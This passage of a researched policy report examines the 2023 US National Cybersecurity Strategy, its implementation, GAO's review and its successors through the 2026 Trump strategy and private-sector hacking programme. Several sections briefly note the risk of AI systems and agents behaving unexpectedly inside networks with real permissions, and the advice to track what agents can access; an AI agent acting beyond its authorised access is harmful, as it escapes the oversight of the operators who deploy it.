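Pillar four directed federal research money towards computing, biotechnology and clean energy technologies. ONCD also promoted memory-safe programming languages, which stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory allotted to it. These languages eliminate whole classes of vulnerability, so the benefit lasts without anyone having to find each bug.

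A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic. Encryption needed attention before such a computer existed, because an adversary can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Biden had already ordered a move to quantum-resistant encryption in 2022, with 2035 as the target. NIST published three draft standards in August 2023 and final versions a year later. Agencies made the first inventory of their vulnerable systems, and the White House estimated that moving the civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The strategy also called for "cryptographic agility", meaning systems whose encryption can be replaced if someone finds a weakness. This work has survived the change of president better than most of pillar four.

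The White House also wanted security built into clean energy equipment before installation. Solar inverters, batteries and car chargers connect to the grid through software, and the country was about to install huge numbers of them. In September 2023 the Department of Energy announced $39 million for nine national laboratory projects on protecting such equipment. Trump has since abandoned the decarbonisation goals behind this objective, but the devices already installed still need protection.

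The White House called for investment in digital identity, citing data breaches that affected nearly 300 million people in 2021 and billions of dollars in pandemic relief fraud. It proposed NIST research, better standards and support for voluntary digital credentials, such as the mobile driving licences that some states were testing. Executive Order 14144 went further by encouraging agencies to accept digital identity documents for public benefits. Trump deleted that section in June 2025, arguing that it would help illegal immigrants obtain benefits.

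Finally, the United States had hundreds of thousands of unfilled cybersecurity jobs. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published a separate workforce strategy in July 2023, and by the following March more than 90 organisations had made commitments under it, including to hire over 13,000 people. ONCD also pushed agencies to drop degree requirements for jobs that did not need them. It did not report how many of those hires would have happened anyway.

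### What the strategy said about AI

The strategy mentions AI in five short passages, and none of the 27 objectives is devoted to it.

| Page | Context | What it says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Emerging trends | AI systems, "which can act in ways unexpected to even their own creators", add complexity and risk to important technology |
| 6 | Existing policy | The administration was securing new technologies partly through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative |
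| 23 | Opening of pillar four | AI and quantum computing would bring "revolutionary changes", making the shortage of security investment more urgent |
| 24 | Objective 4.2, research | AI is among the areas in which agencies would fund work on cybersecurity and resilience |
| 25 | Objective 4.2, research | AI belongs to the computing family of technologies that research should help secure |

AI matters to cybersecurity in at least three ways. AI systems need protection from theft and tampering. Defenders can use AI to find flaws or spot intruders, and attackers can use it to write convincing messages or break into networks. The strategy addressed only the protection of AI systems, mainly through research. The wording on page 24 was broad enough to cover research into defensive AI but didn't mention it, and no passage discussed attackers using AI.

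The warning on page 2 is about a different problem, which is that an AI system can behave unexpectedly even without an attacker. It is the most striking of the five passages, but the White House attached no specific commitment to it. AI products are software, so the proposals on liability and purchasing would presumably have applied to them. However, the White House did not discuss how a vendor could take reasonable precautions against behaviour it could not predict.

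Timing partly explains this, since officials did much of the drafting in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November. By the week after the strategy's launch, Owen (2023) was reporting in *New gov't cybersecurity strategy rolls out amid AI buzz* that experts were concerned criminals would exploit AI.

### AI in the 2024 documents

ONCD's May 2024 posture report gave AI much more space than the strategy had. It named AI as one of five trends that had changed the security environment in 2023, alongside ransomware, commercial spyware, attacks through suppliers and new risks to critical infrastructure.

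The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) noted that security teams had long used machine learning to filter email and identify malware. It thought newer tools could detect unusual network traffic, coordinate the protection of complex systems and relieve overstretched staff. Developers might also use AI to find vulnerabilities in new code, and eventually to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages. ONCD judged that language models could not yet write commercially useful secure code without human help, but AI progress has since made that judgment out of date.

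ONCD worried most about attackers using AI to persuade people. Criminals with little money or skill could generate tailored text, images, audio and video in many languages for phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. ONCD also discussed censorship and surveillance by authoritarian governments. It expected defenders to use AI to find software flaws, but said nothing specific about attackers using AI to find and exploit them.

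The commitments on AI came from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. It set up a programme to develop AI tools that find and fix vulnerabilities in critical software. The Department of Homeland Security would create an AI safety board and issue guidelines for infrastructure operators. Developers of certain powerful models would have to tell the Commerce Department how well they could defend against sophisticated attackers.

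The second version of the strategy's implementation plan came out alongside the posture report. None of its 100 initiatives has AI in its title. One on digital identity, which mentions evaluating facial recognition, comes about as close to AI as any. The administration was in effect running its AI security work through a separate executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

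### Cloud services and the know-your-customer rule

AI was also part of the strategy's programme under objective 2.4, which aimed to stop foreign hackers from using American computers. A hacker who rents a server in the United States can make an attack look like ordinary domestic traffic, and American intelligence agencies face strict legal limits on monitoring inside the country. Hackers often rent through foreign resellers several steps removed from the American company that owns the machines, so the company may not know who the customer is when a victim complains or a court demands records.

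The strategy relied on an order that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. To implement the order, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule in January 2024. Cloud providers would have to collect and verify the identities of foreign customers, keep records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Commerce could restrict or ban accounts linked to particular people or countries. Providers with an approved programme for preventing abuse could obtain an exemption from the identity checks.

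The AI provision came from Executive Order 14110. A cloud provider would have to report to Commerce when a foreign customer used its computers to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The order set a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any developer was then known to have used for a model. The government already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips remotely. Officials would at least have learned from the reports when this was happening.

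A state-backed hacker can get past the identity checks with stolen documents or a front company, while the checks inconvenience honest customers and may drive them to a foreign provider. The reports on AI training looked more practical, because training a model of that size takes thousands of chips and few customers could do it unnoticed.

ONCD counted the initiative as complete by May 2024, because the plan had required Commerce only to publish a proposal. Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the AI reporting requirement lost its main basis, although his own 2021 order on customer identity remained. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Trump's 2026 strategy drops the know-your-customer proposal.

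### AI agents in critical infrastructure

By autumn 2026 ONCD was encouraging infrastructure operators to adopt AI quickly. In a talk on September 29, national cyber director Sean Cairncross said the government was working with industry to "get models deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible" so that operators could use them to secure their systems (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). He said the arrival of Mythos that spring, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had "crystallized" the administration's work. He also told chief executives to keep track of the AI agents in their systems and supply chains, including who had authorised them, what they could access and where they were running. This advice addresses a risk that the 2023 strategy barely addressed, that of an AI system acting inside a company's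 network with real permissions, but it leaves the checking to companies. Cairncross conceded that replacing ageing, unsupported systems was less "sexy", but he wanted incentives for that too.

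## How much was carried out, and how does the strategy compare with those before and after it?

In July 2023, the White House published a plan for carrying out the strategy. It divided the 27 objectives into 69 initiatives and gave each a lead agency and a quarter in which it was due. ONCD met with the responsible officials every month to check progress.

Agencies met most of the early deadlines. ONCD staff told GAO that 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of September 2023 were complete. In May 2024, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had met the deadlines for 33 of the 36 initiatives (92%) due by the end of March. Work continued on the other three, and another 33 initiatives were due over the following two years.

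The second version of the plan came out the same day and had 100 initiatives, 31 of them new, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Version 2 of the National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2024). The total seems to include all 69 from the first version, so about a third of the 100 were already finished. The new ones included security goals for hospitals, a coordinating council for schools and a programme to deter teenagers from cybercrime. ONCD had promised to update the plan every year, but no third version came out before Biden left office in January 2025. The White House does not appear to have published a later count.

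### What the completion rate measured

Many initiatives required an agency to produce a document. The Defense Department had to write a cyber strategy, the State Department had to publish an international one, and ONCD and the Office of Management and Budget had to send agencies a memo on budget priorities. The know-your-customer initiative needed only a proposed rule to count as complete. Such work may improve security later, but it raises the completion rate whether or not anyone acts on the document. The completion rate also gives a budget memo the same weight as the national incident-reporting rule.

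In February 2024 GAO judged the strategy and the first version of the plan against six features it thinks a national strategy should have. It had used the same six in 2020 to review the first Trump administration's 2018 strategy and its accompanying plan.

| Feature | 2018 strategy and plan | 2023 strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Full | Full |
| Roles, responsibilities and coordination | Full | Full |
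| Integration and implementation | Full | Full |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | Not full | Full |
| Goals, activities and performance measures | Not full | Partial |
| Resources, investments and risk management | Not full | Partial |

The rise from three full marks to four roughly measures how much the planning improved. It probably overstates the progress on risk assessment, because GAO gave Biden's officials credit partly for identifying where agencies would need to assess risks in the future. But there was a real improvement in the goals row that the totals don't reflect. The earlier plan listed 191 activities, and GAO found that 46 of them had no goals and timelines and 160 did not identify the resources needed. National Security Council staff made only "periodic check-ins" on progress. Under the 2023 plan, every initiative had a due date, and ONCD tracked them all.

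The first of GAO's two recommendations was to develop measures of outcomes, meaning the changes the initiatives were supposed to bring about. ONCD staff had planned to use the percentage of initiatives completed on time as their overall measure. They told GAO that meaningful outcome measures did not yet exist anywhere in cybersecurity, and ONCD later called this an open research problem.

GAO replied that ONCD could, for example, count the warnings CISA produced from incident reports and survey their recipients, track how many takedowns agencies carried out and how quickly, or use the Treasury's figures on ransomware. ONCD objected that these also measured output. It was right about the warnings and takedowns, since the number of both can rise while attacks get worse. The survey and the ransomware figures come closer to what GAO wanted.

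Data on attacks and losses would need careful interpretation. If ransomware attacks fell from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share that victims reported rose from 20% to 50%, the number of reported attacks would double. The FBI received reports of about $10.3 billion in losses from internet crime in 2022, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the figure for 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. That increase doesn't suggest that crime became less profitable, which was a goal of the strategy. But much of the money goes to investment fraud and other scams, which safer software would do little to prevent.

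The second recommendation was to estimate the costs of the more expensive initiatives. GAO's examples included a new support office at CISA and more cybercrime lawyers at the Justice Department. ONCD agreed to work on outcome measures but rejected the recommendation on costs, saying that budget rules barred agencies from publishing their future spending plans and that many of the costs were part of agencies' ordinary budgets. The budget rules are a better reason for not publishing estimates than for not making them. The objection about ordinary budgets is weak when applied to a single office, since GAO was not asking for the cost of the whole strategy.

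Both recommendations were still open in August 2025, when GAO last updated their status. ONCD officials expected to satisfy the first with a 2026 update to the implementation plan, but in March 2026 the White House replaced the strategy that the plan was meant to carry out.

The government lost another source of evidence about what was going wrong. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts created under a 2021 order by Biden, studied major incidents much as accident investigators study plane crashes. In April 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email. The 2023 strategy called for a law to make the board permanent, but Congress did not pass one. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese breaches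 of American phone companies.

### Was 2023 a break with the past?

The 2023 strategy has a reputation for ending two decades of voluntary policy, and it does differ in this way from the first strategy, issued under President George W. Bush in 2003. The *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* said that regulation would not become a primary means of security and that the market was expected to provide the main push. It gave advice to everyone from home users to large companies, and encouraged software makers to consider safer default settings. In 2023, Biden's officials wanted vendors to take over much of what the 2003 strategy had asked of home users.

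In January 2008 President George W. Bush started the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a mostly classified programme of 12 projects. The Obama administration kept it and published a summary. The projects included connecting the government's cyber centres, detecting intruders on civilian agencies' networks, coordinating research, expanding cyber education and managing supply chain risk. The 2023 strategy also covered all of these areas.

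Trump's 2018 strategy was closer still, although its four pillars sounded more nationalist. Cronk's *White House Releases First National Cyber Strategy in 15 Years* lists them as protecting the American people and homeland, promoting prosperity, preserving peace through strength, and advancing American influence. Under these headings, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Strengthening America's Cybersecurity* promised to improve incident reporting, strengthen the workforce, encourage responsible behaviour by states and impose consequences on those that misbehaved. Both strategies describe the military tools available to the president in the same words, "both kinetic and cyber".

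Biden's officials acknowledged that their strategy continued many priorities of the 2018 strategy it replaced, and that it developed work begun under the 2008 initiative.

The table compares the four full strategies. The 2008 initiative is missing because it was a set of projects.

| | 2003 | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 76 pages | 40 pages | 39 pages | 7 pages |
| Pillars | 5 (called priorities) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
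| Regulation | Voluntary action preferred | Mostly partnership and incentives | Minimum requirements for critical infrastructure | Fewer and simpler rules |
| Vendor liability | No proposal; encouragement to ship safer defaults | No proposal; promotion of safer defaults | A new law, with a safe harbor | No proposal; a promise to "address liability" |
| Offensive operations | Reserved the right to respond to attacks | Military cyber operations among the possible responses | Continuous disruption campaigns, with the military among the tools | Offensive operations, plus incentives for companies to disrupt attackers |
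| AI | No policy | A promise to examine its uses and risks | Five short passages, mostly on research | Security for AI systems, and AI agents for defence and disruption |

The 2023 strategy differs most from the others on regulation and vendor liability. On regulation, it changed stated policy more than practice. Federal energy regulators had approved mandatory cybersecurity standards for the power grid in January 2008, and TSA had been issuing its pipeline directives for almost two years when Biden's strategy came out. It was new, however, for a president's strategy to treat requirements as a normal tool for every critical sector. The liability proposal had no real counterpart in the earlier strategies and is the main reason to call 2023 a break from them, but Congress never passed the law it called for.

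### The March 2026 strategy

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) gives each of its six pillars a paragraph or two. The pillars are shaping adversary behaviour, "common sense" regulation, federal networks, critical infrastructure, emerging technologies, and the workforce.

The sharpest reversal is on regulation. Biden's officials had concluded that voluntary measures produced inadequate results. Trump's officials argue that rules can turn cyber defence into a "costly checklist" that delays preparation and response, and they promise to streamline those rules. They also promise to "address liability", which probably means protecting companies from lawsuits because it appears in the same sentence as a promise to reduce compliance burdens, though the text is ambiguous.

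The 2026 strategy also drops the first of Biden's two shifts. It has no equivalent of the "best-positioned actors", and it asks every American to take practical steps to protect themselves and their families. It adds that citizens "do not stand alone", but the help it offers is mainly government action against attackers, with little about demanding better products from vendors. International partnerships no longer have their own pillar, although the strategy mentions allies in several places and calls on them to carry a fair share of the cost. The main text never names China or Russia, the two countries at the top of Biden's list of threats.

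Much of the rest of Trump's strategy continues earlier policy. His officials kept the aims of dismantling criminals' infrastructure and cutting off their money. They also kept the modernisation of federal networks, including cloud services and "zero-trust" designs, which check each user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The move to quantum-resistant encryption, which goes back at least to the 2018 strategy, and the effort to train more cybersecurity workers continue too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that all six pillars mirror earlier policies, and traced the first to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had recommended creating ONCD. It also noted that the administration had rescinded some of Biden's measures for securing federal networks while keeping the same goals.

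AI gets far more attention than it did in 2023. The administration wants to secure data centres, models and the data behind them, and to use AI tools to detect and deceive intruders. It also wants to adopt AI agents quickly to defend networks and disrupt attackers. The text has almost nothing on what happens if those agents behave unexpectedly, the one AI risk that Biden's officials had singled out.

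The administration argues that earlier governments tinkered "at the edges" while the threats grew, and that attackers will stop only if they face consequences for attacking Americans. Its examples include the seizure of $15 billion from online scammers and the use of cyber operations in military action against Iran and Venezuela. In its announcement, the White House also promised unprecedented coordination between government and the private sector. The argument for consequences has some force, since years of defensive advice had not made crime unprofitable. But a large seizure is an output, like the takedowns that GAO wanted ONCD to count, and does not show whether other criminals were deterred.

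Critics focused on how little the 2026 strategy explains. Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America* (2026) counted only five pages of actual text, called it the shortest US cyber strategy in a decade and found no substantive guidance on how the government would carry it out. The lack of a plan matters more than the length, because the 2018 strategy was nearly six times as long and its plan was still full of gaps. The main text of the 2026 strategy names no federal agency and sets no deadlines, so by itself it would probably do badly on GAO's criteria. The national cyber director had said that an action plan would accompany the strategy, but the Congressional Research Service could not find one in March, and ONCD's news page on the White House site still did not list one in June.

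The other main criticism concerns capacity. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, saw a gap between the administration's ambitions and its deep cuts to CISA, and Cybersecurity Dive questioned whether the shrunken agency could lead the work on critical infrastructure. Trump had also pressed states to do more of that work, which local leaders said they could not afford. The strategy takes a softer line, describing the states' role as a complement to federal efforts. CISA has since started to rebuild. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, reported in November that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance and that the agency planned to hire at least 600 more people.

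### Companies as hackers

The clearest departure from the 2023 strategy is the role of private companies in attacking criminals. Biden's officials wanted companies to share information and help with takedowns. Trump's officials promised to "unleash the private sector", which the Congressional Research Service took to suggest that companies would act against attackers directly and independently. It asked who would vet the companies and approve the targets, and what legal protection and insurance the companies would have.

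Trump answered some of these questions on August 12, 2026. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a programme in which companies can break into foreign criminal groups' systems to spy on them or damage them, though the companies do not act independently.

1. A company passes vetting and signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The department can require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks the contract.
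2. The company gathers information about threats, including from private clients and from state and local agencies, and proposes an operation.
3. Two directors, one from each department, review the proposal. The company can act only with written approval and under government supervision.
4. If the operation strays beyond what the directors approved, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, the company must stop and report it.

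The directors cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. The memorandum also places the operations within federal law enforcement, apparently to fit an exemption in the main US anti-hacking law. It offers less on civil lawsuits and insurance.

The hardest problem may be telling criminal groups from state-run ones. The programme covers only groups that no foreign government runs, but officials are to assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Some Russian gangs have loose or hidden ties to the state, so an American company could end up attacking people who work for Russian intelligence, and Moscow might not accept that the attack was a police matter. The memorandum requires officials to coordinate with the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies, which should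 catch some of these cases.

Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, thought the memorandum sent adversaries an important signal, but that much would depend on how the government carried it out and how much risk companies would accept. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was still defending the programme in late September. He said letting businesses help deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

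### New leadership at ONCD

Cairncross had run ONCD since August 2025 and oversaw the 2026 strategy. His departure became public on November 19, 2026. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that he had lost favour with Trump as he clashed with other officials over AI security. Trump first made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting director, but within days he decided to nominate her for the permanent job. *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (Starks, 2026) explains that a nominee cannot also serve as acting director. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is therefore running the office until the Senate confirms her. Clayton also leads the White House's AI task force. ONCD has shrunk during Trump's second term.
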